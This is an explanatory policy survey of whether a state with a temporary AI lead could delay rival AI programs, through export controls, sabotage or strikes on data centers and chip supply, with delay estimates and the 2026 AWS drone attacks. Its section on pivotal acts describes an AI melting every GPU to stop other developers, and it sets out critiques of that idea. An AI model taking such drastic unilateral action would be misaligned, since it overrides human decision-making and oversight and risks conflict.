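# Using a temporary AI lead to disable or delay rival AI programs

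## What would it mean to disable or delay a rival's AI program?

Disabling a rival's AI program means stopping another state or company from building the most capable artificial intelligence, and delaying it means making that work take longer. The methods range from cutting off the rival's supply of chips to sabotage, threats and open attack. Most writing on the subject focuses on the United States and China. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running survey by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI trends, places the two far ahead of every other country. The *leader* is the state or developer with the most capable AI at a given time, and the *followers* are those behind it.

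People consider such drastic measures because of what they expect AI to become. Many researchers anticipate artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human performance on a wide range of tasks, followed by superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". If only one state had superintelligence, it might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

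### The parts of an AI program

An AI program is a developer's or state's whole effort to build frontier AI. Its physical parts are AI chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity that runs them. These supply *compute*, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models. The other parts are information and people: training data, algorithms (the methods and code for training), model weights and researchers. Model weights are the numbers that a training run produces, and they make up the finished model once loaded onto suitable chips.

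An outsider can destroy a rival's chips or keep the rival from getting them. According to Stanford's institute for AI research (Stanford HAI, 2026), a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. China's main alternative is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Smuggling limits how well denial works. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's total compute.

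Data centers and power supplies are in fixed locations, and an owner who loses them can rebuild them, though slowly. The owner may not have to wait, because much of the world's AI compute lies outside the top laboratories, according to Epoch AI, and a determined government could move the work to machines that now do something else. A rival may also rent compute abroad, and cutting off that access requires no violence. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese developer Zhipu pushed back its release calendar after Washington tightened the rules on renting out advanced chips in Asia. If the report is right, this is the kind of delay at issue.

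Destroying one copy of a model's weights or code achieves little if the owner has kept another, and stealing a copy leaves the original in place. Followers can also copy capability without stealing files, through *distillation*, in which they train their own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from a larger DeepSeek model. The American developer Anthropic has reported that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic claims that its countermeasures have since cut this collection by 90 to 99%, but it doubts that they will stay effective. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

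Researchers take the longest to replace, and they hold much of the algorithmic knowledge in their heads. A program that loses its buildings but keeps its people and a backup of its weights has lost time and money, but it can restart as soon as it finds chips. The policy debate therefore keeps returning to compute, which is physical, scarce and hard to replace quickly. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) goes further, arguing that talent, data and algorithms make no difference without sufficient compute. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it sells frontier models and campaigns for tighter export controls. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier with a small fraction of American compute, which suggests that the other inputs, along with copying, matter a good deal.

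### Terms

*Sabotage* is deliberate damage to a rival's program, covert or open, by cyber, human or physical means. A *kinetic attack* is physical destruction by missiles, bombs, drones or explosives.

A *preventive* attack aims to stop a threat that the attacker expects to grow. A *preemptive* attack is launched in the belief that the other side is about to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to thwart its rise, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Both ideas were preventive, since neither rested on signs of an imminent Soviet or Chinese attack. A preemptive attacker needs evidence about the coming days, while a preventive attacker relies on a longer-term forecast, and forecasts about AI are notoriously poor. Nearly every attack discussed in this field is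 preventive, because training a model is not an attack. The exception is an attack by a program's owner who believes that a rival is about to disable the program and strikes first.

*Deterrence* is a threat meant to keep someone from doing something, such as starting a training run. *Compellence* is a threat meant to make someone do something or stop what they are already doing, such as shutting down a run in progress. Compellence is usually harder because the target has to back down visibly. The two are difficult to separate in AI because developers train models more or less continuously, so a threat against "building superintelligence" may sound like deterrence but still require a rival to halt current work. Hendrycks and colleagues build on deterrence in their proposed standoff, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each power expects rivals to sabotage a rush for AI dominance.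 Carrying out sabotage takes capacity away whether or not the target agrees to anything, so it is neither deterrence nor compellence, though it may make later threats more believable.

Delaying a rival's AI program means the rival reaches some capability months later than it otherwise would, then carries on. Ending the program means the rival never reaches that capability. A single strike is unlikely to end a large state's program, because knowledge, people and copied weights tend to survive an attack. Ending it would take years of denying the rival chips, repeated attacks, or a decision by the rival to give up. Disabling a program falls between delaying and ending it, because the program stops working for as long as its owner needs to rebuild it.

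*Hardening* a program means making it harder to damage, through security, underground facilities, dispersal or spare capacity. An *escalation ladder* is a list of hostile acts ranked from mildest to most severe, and a *red line* is a stated limit that, if crossed, is meant to trigger a known response. *Verification* means checking that a rival keeps to agreed limits on AI development.

### Who attacks whom

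The debate often mixes three situations that have little in common beyond the damage.

In one situation, a leader attacks a follower to keep its lead and gain more time for safety work, for consolidating its position, or for both. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, addresses this situation when it recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

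A follower may also attack a leader to escape domination. The attack succeeds if it keeps the leader from gaining a decisive lead, even if the follower never catches up. But the follower has to act before the leader's AI is good enough to blunt the attack or make the leader's retaliation unbearable. MAIM, in which rivals sabotage whoever bids for dominance, mostly concerns this situation.

A third party might also attack both programs. This might be a state with no frontier program of its own that fears domination by either power, or fears that one of them will lose control of its AI, an accident that Hendrycks and colleagues stress would endanger every state. But if the third party damages one program much more than the other, it gives the lead to the less damaged one.

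An argument that holds in one of these situations may fail in another. If large data centers are easy to damage, followers can credibly threaten a leader, but that doesn't mean a leader would gain by attacking a follower, because the leader has large data centers too, and probably more of them. The difference between companies and states also matters. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A company can lobby for export controls or refuse to serve a competitor, but it would be committing a crime if it hacked or physically attacked one, so the attackers in most of this literature are states.

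### How large leads are now

Estimates from 2026 mostly put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones. The most carefully documented estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, a model eight months older. CAISI scored each model's ability from its results on benchmark tasks of varying difficulty, using a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving any given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, which implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were roughly twelve times better.

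DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which gives a developer less chance to tune for them. Its figure is also close to other estimates. Epoch AI finds an average gap of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14, though the newest models in that comparison date from December 2025. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a more recent analysis, puts the gap at six to seven months, and in late November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported a projection that it could widen to nine.

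Some measures appear to contradict this, but they compare test scores rather than time, and the results depend heavily on the test. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that top Chinese models trailed by just 3% on benchmark scores in early October, down from 15% earlier in the year. Stanford's AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed" after the leading American model's margin fell to 2.7% in March, Business Today (2026) reports. The Bloomberg figure matches scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one leaderboard, LiveBench. On another, the Artificial Analysis index, Tom's Hardware gives 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one, a gap of 28%. (Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in ways that somewhat lowered Chinese models' relative standing.) The gap also varies by field. In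 CAISI's tests, V4 nearly kept pace on science questions but scored an estimated 32% on hard cybersecurity tasks, against 71% for GPT-5.5. A joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American government testing bodies, also found a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, well below the newest frontier models in cyber capability.

A program that lost everything except access to chips could restart from an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone can download, because no attack can recall weights that the public already holds. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. Chinese laboratories publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so this figure and the seven-month national gap partly describe the same models. The difference between the two figures gives a fair idea of how rough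 such estimates are.

The United States leads China by far more in compute than in capability. Epoch AI estimated from customs data in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. An earlier Epoch AI count, covering large chip clusters as of May 2025, gave shares of about three-quarters and 15%. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage at 16 to 1, more than twice the roughly 7 to 1 implied by Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate. Such figures also depend on how analysts count smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad.

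China has a seventh of the compute but stays close to the United States partly by following it. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. ChinaTalk estimates that if China couldn't follow, it would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap. So a leader could perhaps widen its lead considerably just by becoming harder to copy.

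### Why months matter

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded, as 80,000 Hours quotes him, that "every month counts". To see how an attack could change such a lead, suppose the leader is *g* months ahead, and an attack sets the follower back *d* months but also slows the leader by *c* months through retaliation, diverted effort or lost suppliers. The new lead is *g + d − c*. With a lead of seven months, a six-month setback for the follower and a two-month delay for the leader, the lead grows to eleven months. If the follower attacks instead, and the leader loses six months while the follower loses two, the lead shrinks to three months and the follower is still behind. Attacking would also slow a follower that learns from the leader's models, because a stalled leader gives it less to copy.

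Setbacks also wear off. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, so a program that can still buy chips needs a shrinking share of new supply to replace a given loss. Governments are also slow, and one that takes five months to notice a rival's advance, agree on what it means and prepare a response has used up most of a seven-month lead before it acts. Published estimates of the gap may not reflect the leader's actual position, because CAISI and others compare released models and laboratories can hold stronger ones back.

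A short lead might also grow without any attack if AI speeds up AI research, because the first developer to use its models to build better ones would get further ahead. Anthropic argues that more compute allows more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and that this loop speeds up as models take over more of the research. It thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months with stricter controls on chips and distillation. Others dispute whether the loop favors the leader for long. If a follower reaches the same stage seven months later and speeds up in the same way, it is still seven months behind, although the difference in capability during those months could be enormous. For the lag itself to grow, the leader must move faster at every stage, or the follower must lose its means of copying. ChinaTalk also notes that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively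 more compute, which would reduce the benefit of a leader's advantage in chips. Epoch's record since 2023 shows a gap that has moved between four and 14 months, but it mostly predates heavy use of AI in AI research, so it can't show whether the loop would widen the gap.

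## Why might a leader use its advantage to stop its rivals?

At today's gap, a leader can expect its follower to reach each new capability about seven months later. Several writers have given reasons why a leader might try to prevent that, and the length of delay it would need differs greatly depending on the reason.

### To dominate

The classic account is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which asks whether the first project to build superintelligence would get far enough ahead to dominate the world. Bostrom's answer depends on how long the jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence takes. If it takes days or weeks, the first project probably finishes before anyone else begins, so it has no need to attack. If it takes decades, several projects probably make the jump side by side. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible. An attack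 would matter most in this middle case, since delaying a rival by some months could decide whether the leader has a serious competitor.

A project with a decisive strategic advantage could suppress its competitors and form what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He did not assume that it would. The United States, for example, was the only nuclear power between 1945 and 1949 and could have threatened to destroy any rival program, but it held back. Bostrom thought human leaders might show similar restraint because they are unsure how decisive their advantage is, disagree among themselves and worry about the downsides of a takeover. He also thought restraint could fail, because a losing project may be tempted to strike and the front-runner, expecting this, may be tempted to strike first.

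All this assumes that superintelligence quickly brings power. CNAS doubts that this would happen automatically, because a state would have to apply AGI to specific valuable tasks and do them more cheaply than by other means. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring its developer military advantages. But most wars are limited, and political will and resources often decide them more than technology does. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that no single AI threshold confers a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one, because competitors keep replicating each other's advances.

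Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replied that Amodei asserted this more than he demonstrated it. Bauschard asked how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would lead to military domination, and why the calculation leaves out manufacturing, energy and alliances.

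These objections work well against a seven-month lead in today's models, but less well against the system Bostrom had in mind, which could itself speed up manufacturing, weapons design and research. A government deciding whether to attack would have to act on its beliefs about how much advantage its lead gave it, which might be wrong. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, which describes exercises about a race to AGI, found that participants' views of the first-mover advantage shaped how seriously they considered options that could help American AI but undermine stability in a crisis.

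### To stop a careless rival

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that nobody knows how to control an AI much smarter than humans, and that whoever builds one without knowing how will kill everyone. In his view, a leader can't make the world safe just by being careful, because a less careful developer will soon be able to build the same thing. He guessed that two years after the first developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too.

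His answer was a *pivotal act*, a single large action that prevents anyone else from building uncontrolled AGI. His best-known illustration is an AI that melts every GPU, the type of chip most used for AI training. He offered it to show the scale of action needed, not as an actual plan. A pivotal act must stop developers who have barely started as well as the nearest follower, and it must keep working.

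Yudkowsky also identified the main difficulty. An AI too weak to be dangerous is probably too weak to stop every other developer, and he argued that nobody had named a task that escapes this problem. The leader would have to trust a very powerful AI with an extreme task just when its methods of control were least proven. (He has since called for states to enforce a global halt.)

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to this approach in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He knew people who argued, sometimes jokingly, that the best way to reduce the risk of extinction was for a team with safe AGI to forcibly shut down all other AGI projects, even if without violence. Critch argued that the intention does damage long before anyone acts on it. A laboratory that plans to disable its competitors gives them, and every government, a reason to treat it as a threat. They may hide their work, stop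 sharing safety findings, hurry, or try to disable the laboratory first. The plan also makes the laboratory's own project less safe, because its team has to work fast and in secret, without outside checks. Critch thought successful AI laboratories did not share this philosophy.

In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through separate acts. He acknowledged that this would take more coordination but expected it to be more feasible and to involve less extreme risks.

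Defenders of the pivotal act welcomed the idea of a shared process but objected to treating the original concept as indecent to discuss, since a single act might still be necessary. Others answered that the concept draws people's thinking toward sudden, powerful interventions and away from gradual ones whose effects are easier to correct.

Much of this dispute is about time. Governments and companies can take years to agree on anything, and Yudkowsky estimates they have about two. If he is right about both the danger and the timing, a shared process may finish too late. But Critch's point about hostility still applies, because rivals who learn of the plan have a strong reason to speed up, which leaves the leader less time to carry it out.

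### To gain time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treated a lead as a safety margin in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to automate AI research and go from human level to superintelligence very quickly, and he expected the hardest safety problems to arise during that jump. He argued that a leader only two months ahead would have no margin for safety, while one two years ahead could use part of its lead to get safety right. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build this margin by protecting laboratories from espionage and keeping the largest data centers at home. He did not ask it to attack China's program. But if a longer lead leaves more time for safety work, delaying the follower seems to improve safety too, and it is possible to work out how much delay a leader would need.

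*A worked example.* Suppose a leader reaches a dangerous level of capability six months before its rival and needs 18 months of safety work before it can go further. The rival reaches the same level in month 6, so for the next 12 months only its own caution stops it from going further first. To close that gap, the leader must delay the rival by at least 12 months. If the safety work takes *s* months, the lead is *g* months and the delay is *d* months, the requirement is

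*d ≥ s − g*.

An attack may also slow the leader's own work. If this adds *c* months to the safety work, the requirement becomes

*d ≥ s − g + c*.

If *c* is four months, the leader needs to delay the rival by 16 months. An attack that set the rival back by 12 months would leave the leader four months short. If the disruption lasts throughout the safety work and slows it by a quarter, 18 months of work takes 24 months, and the necessary delay rises to 18 months.

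The delay the leader needs also depends on how the rival responds. If the rival recovers from the attack and then works one and a half times as fast, because its government now treats the program as an emergency, it would finish its remaining six months of work in four. The leader would then need a delay of 14 months instead of 12, even if the leader itself didn't slow down. The leader has to make this calculation for every rival. A second rival nine months behind would have to be delayed by nine months, or it would overtake the leader despite the attack on the first.

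The delay needed depends heavily on the starting lead. If the lead is three to eight months, as in most 2026 estimates, 18 months of safety work would require delaying rivals by 10 to 15 months. With The Cipher Brief's lower figure of two to three months, the delay would have to be 15 to 16 months. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how long the safety work would take either. If the leader finds after 18 months that it needs another 18, it would have to delay its rivals by another 18 months too, and repeated attacks would begin to look like the permanent stop that Yudkowsky described.

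### The CNAS report

Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, brought the subject to a much wider audience with the report *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026. Stokes makes no judgment about whether AGI will come. He assumes a world in which it is imminent or already exists, and considers the choices facing Washington and Beijing in four phases:

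- both states are pursuing AGI
- one state is on the cusp of it
- one state has it and the other does not
- both states have it

He warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. A government would then find it hard to time an intervention, because it might not know that its rival was about to reach AGI until the rival had reached it.

Stokes considers diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic responses if China gets close to AGI or builds it first. He raises the possibility of a surprise Chinese breakthrough, in which case the United States would be about to lose its lead or would already have lost it. One passage, quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, describes attempts to "sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Here the state that is behind carries out the sabotage,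 so the passage is little help in judging whether a leader with a comfortable lead should attack.

Stokes thinks espionage would be justified by law and accepted norms, given China's alleged record of taking American technology. But he says American intelligence agencies have for decades not been set up to gather technological secrets. He writes that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He treats kinetic attacks as the final and most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation, and warns that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. Any planning for strikes, including preventive ones, would have to consider the risk of a general war.

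None of the report's nine recommendations is to attack China's data centers. The closest is an exercise in which officials would play through scenarios to learn "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI effort. Stokes also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, which goes further than an exercise but got less press coverage than the idea of strikes. The report also recommends opening diplomatic channels on AI with China and allies, keeping American resources and technology from helping China's AI development, and tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. The exercise would depend on that tracking, because officials can't decide when to intervene unless they can tell how close a rival is to AGI.

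Some accounts blurred the difference between examining military strikes and recommending them. Wilkins (2026) kept the word "consider" in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, but an AI-generated database entry, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), called the strikes a recommendation. TechRadar wrote that Stokes presents AGI as inevitable, but he does not. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times compared such talk to terrorism in *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*.

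Still, the critics had grounds to object. At an online event after the report came out, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other parts of the government should start working out what intelligence would justify such actions. That preparation would let the government attack sooner. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centers because of how China might use them in future "would be the height of recklessness".

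### Other ways to use a lead

A leader can often get the extra time it wants without attacking anyone. In the worked example, extending the lead from six months to 12 would cut the necessary delay from 12 months to six. Better security could extend the lead by about that much, if ChinaTalk is right about how much China gains by following American work. Unlike an attack, it wouldn't invite retaliation.

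The leader can also prepare for the follower to catch up. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, so that it can deter AI-fueled conflict without disrupting its own technological progress. If a country can survive a rival's arrival at AGI, it has less reason to risk a war to prevent it. But resilience may not help against an uncontrolled superintelligence, so this strategy does little to address Yudkowsky's fears.

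A leader could also use its advantage to bargain. Aschenbrenner himself proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for accepting limits on the technology. He hoped this would prevent a last attempt at sabotage by the losing side. If the rival complied, an agreed 12-month pause would give the leader in the worked example all the time it needs, with no retaliation to slow its own work. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP wants the government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying such limits.

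Game theorists disagree about whether the two states would choose restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, though both would gain if both cooperated. In his model, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, yet the states sabotage each other. The incentives get worse when he adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds of play, or the possibility of a preemptive strike. By contrast, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.

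Results like these depend on the payoffs the modeler assigns. When Root includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control, cooperation becomes possible in his model too. The main question is how large those shared dangers are compared with the prize for winning, which can't be determined by modeling alone.

A leader that expects to win has less to gain from an attack. If it puts its chance of finishing first at 90% and thinks sabotage would raise that to 95%, it would be risking war for five percentage points. If its chance were 50% and sabotage would raise it to 80%, it would gain 30 points, so the temptation grows as the lead shrinks. This reasoning applies to a leader that wants to dominate, and it fits the CNAS scenario, in which a Chinese breakthrough prompts consideration of intervention. A leader that mainly fears a careless rival may still want to attack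 even when it expects to win, because finishing first would not stop the rival from completing its own system later.

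## How much time would attacks on data centers or cuts in chip supply buy?

To get 18 months for safety work, a leader with today's lead would have to delay its rival by 10 to 15 months. Whether an attack on compute could cause that long a delay depends mostly on how quickly the rival can replace its chips. For a 2026 quantitative model of attacks on American and Chinese compute, its author estimates a delay of very roughly one to five years. In the model, attacks on data centers alone cause much shorter delays, and a determined defender can recover much of the lost time.

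### How the strike model works

The analysis starts with a capability target, either an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers or full superintelligence, and expresses it as an amount of *effective compute*. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If a better algorithm reaches the same performance with half the calculations, the same chips provide twice the effective compute. A program can therefore reach the target with more chips, better software or both.

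The next input is a forecast of each country's compute. The author uses Epoch AI's data to divide an existing forecast of global growth between countries and between the sites within each country. China starts with about 14% of the world's compute. The author lowers this to 9% by the time of the attack, expecting the United States to have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and renting abroad.

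In the model, a country that loses chips also improves its software more slowly, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments and increasingly use AI to design and run them. To simulate an attack, the model removes compute from the forecast, recalculates software progress and measures how much later the defender reaches the target. The simulations vary how much compute the attacker destroys, whether it also hits chip production, whether it keeps attacking, and whether the defender pools its surviving chips.

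### Destroying chips and destroying chip production

In the *minimal* scenarios, the attacker hits either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain. Destroying 50 to 90% of a country's existing compute has little effect on the timeline, because each year adds more compute than the year before.

A simple calculation, much cruder than the model, shows why. Suppose a program's compute doubles every *T* months and new chips keep arriving on schedule after the attack. If the attacker destroys a fraction *f* of the chips, the program reaches *M* times its original compute later than planned by

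*T* × log₂(1 + *f*/*M*) months.

With a doubling time of nine months, the rate that Epoch AI finds for newly sold AI chips, the delays in months are:

| Compute the program needs | Half destroyed | 90% destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| The amount it had before the attack | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| Twice that amount, due in 9 months | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Four times that amount, due in 18 months | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The true delays would be longer, because the program would also lose software progress while short of chips. But even the largest figure is below the minimum of 10 months the leader needs.

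If chip production stops for a year and then resumes where it left off, the program reaches every level of compute above its current one a year late. Only a few factories make and package the most advanced chips, and the author estimates that losing them would probably remove more than 90% of future compute for years. The longest delay from attacking production is nearly ten times the longest delay from attacking data centers.

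A halt in chip production does not affect chips that are already running. It delays a program most if it comes before most of the compute the program will need exists. It causes little delay once the program has installed most of those chips, which is also about when governments would first see clear evidence of very powerful AI. To get the longest delay, a government would have to attack before it had much evidence that the danger was real.

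In the *medium* scenario, the attacker hits both data centers and chip production. The longest possible delay barely increases, but a late attack becomes more useful because a defender that has lost its installed chips depends on new ones again. In the *maximal* scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of the defender's compute and then 90% of whatever new compute arrives each month, which would mean repeatedly bombing the mainland of a nuclear power. These attacks are much more effective because the damaged factories produce few chips, the attacker destroys most of those, and each further loss hurts research more as the remaining stock shrinks.

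No scenario delays the defender by more than three years if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence. By then, in the model, AI is improving algorithms so quickly that better software makes up for the missing chips. The author's ballpark range of one to five years is compatible with this limit if the longest delays come from attacks on chip production well before the final year. But if attacking production delays the defender by five years at most, attacking data centers alone would cause a delay of something like six months at most, which is below the range. The range therefore seems to describe large or early attacks.

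The defender can also shorten the delay by pooling its chips. In the model, the government gives 90% of the surviving compute, and of all later additions, to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses everything for AI research. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium attack. Suppose the leading company has 20% of the country's compute and an attack destroys half of the total. The company then gets 90% of the remaining half, or 45% of the original total, which is more than twice what it had before. If the attack destroys 90% of the total, pooling gives the company only 9%, less than half of what it had. After an attack on chip production alone, the leading project may have more compute than it would have had in peacetime, so the attacker may speed up the program it wanted to stop.

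### What would change the estimate

The delays calculated above apply if the defender keeps building at full speed. They would be longer if an attack also destroyed power equipment that takes years to replace or if builders stayed away, and shorter if the government launched an emergency program and built faster than planned. Each delay is also proportional to the time compute takes to double, so if compute doubled every 12 months instead of nine, every figure in the table would rise by a third.

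The three-year limit depends on AI rapidly improving its own algorithms as it approaches superintelligence. A chip shortage would hold the defender back for longer if this feedback is weaker, or if experiments need more compute, than the author assumes. The defender would recover sooner if progress depends more on researchers' ideas than on experiments. A follower that can still distill the leader's models would also recover sooner.

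The simulations also assume that the attack succeeds. The author expects a serious attack to involve several dozen sites, some of which might need several separate strikes, and considers this enormously difficult against a nuclear-armed equal. It would be harder still for China, which would have more sites to hit, is less able to fight far from home and relies on many of the same chips as the United States. An attack that reached only half of its intended sites would buy less time than the simulations suggest.

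Pooling chips after an attack may shorten the delay less than it does in the model if the defender had already pooled them. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, predicts that China will concentrate its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one of its laboratories can nearly match the Americans.

The delay might also be less useful than its length suggests, because a country that had just been bombed would probably move its AI program into hardened military sites and put defense ahead of caution. A leader that wanted the time for safety work would then face a rival whose program was delayed but more dangerous.

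Finally, the author acknowledges that investors and insurers would be wary of rebuilding sites that an enemy might bomb again, which would lengthen the delay unless the state paid. Iran's attacks on data centers in the Persian Gulf offer some evidence on this.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began airstrikes on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) directly, and a nearby explosion damaged the third, in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, a data center advisory body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because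 AWS hosted American military work there, a claim on which AWS declined to comment.

Drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Amazon divides each of its regions into separate zones so that the others can take over if one fails. The attack disabled two of the three UAE zones at once, and several banks, payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions. The third zone kept running, though some services had problems, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*.

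Two days after the attack, Amazon said that recovery in the UAE was progressing. But in mid-September, more than six months later, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described Amazon data centers in both countries as still offline. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reported that Amazon had been unable to restore the Bahrain facility and one UAE zone, which suggests that the other UAE zone had recovered. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reported that some customers lost data permanently.

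Drones can close a large data center for more than half a year. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) pointed out that such sites are hard to hide and that their guards, fences and cameras protect against intruders but not missiles.

The attacks are weaker evidence about how long a national AI program would stop. AP found that the disruption was limited and local, and Amazon told its customers to move their work to other regions. A training program could also move if it had suitable chips and copies of its weights elsewhere. Amazon had little reason to hurry repairs in a war zone, whereas a government that saw AI as vital to its survival would rebuild as fast as it could. But a frontier training site might take longer to restore, because it holds huge numbers of scarce new chips.

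Attacks may discourage investment for longer than the repairs take. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a planned 5-gigawatt data center complex in the UAE, but by mid-September it still had not signed a lease, according to people familiar with the matter. Nobody has shown that the drones caused the delay. If they did, the model's assumption that the defender keeps building at full speed is too optimistic for projects that depend on private investors, at least in a small country within range of the attacker. The United States or China could more easily pay for rebuilding out of public funds.

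### Dependence on Taiwan

Chip production could also stop for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. TSMC is the dominant maker of AI chips, and its most important factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. A blockade of the island or a war over it could have much the same effect as the modeled attack on production.

Both countries would lose chip supply. The United States would keep its installed compute, which is about seven times China's, but could add few new chips. China would lose imports, because the Nvidia chips that its companies buy, smuggle or rent abroad come from the same factories. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes, for instance, that TSMC makes the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, in Taiwan. China would still have Huawei's chips, so the compute ratio would slowly shift in its favor, though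 very slowly at first because Huawei's output is so small.

The strike model's author warns that a blockade meant to slow American AI might instead frighten the US government into pooling the country's chips, leaving the leading laboratory with more compute than it would otherwise have had. Like any cut in chip production, a blockade would cause the most delay if it came years before superintelligence and the least if it came shortly before.

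### Export controls

A leader can cut a rival's chip supply without force. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. A year later, it extended the rules to less powerful chips and more types of equipment, and required licenses for exports to more countries to stop buyers from routing chips through them, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. An export control that works delays the rival's whole schedule, as a halt in production would, while leaving the leader's own supply intact.

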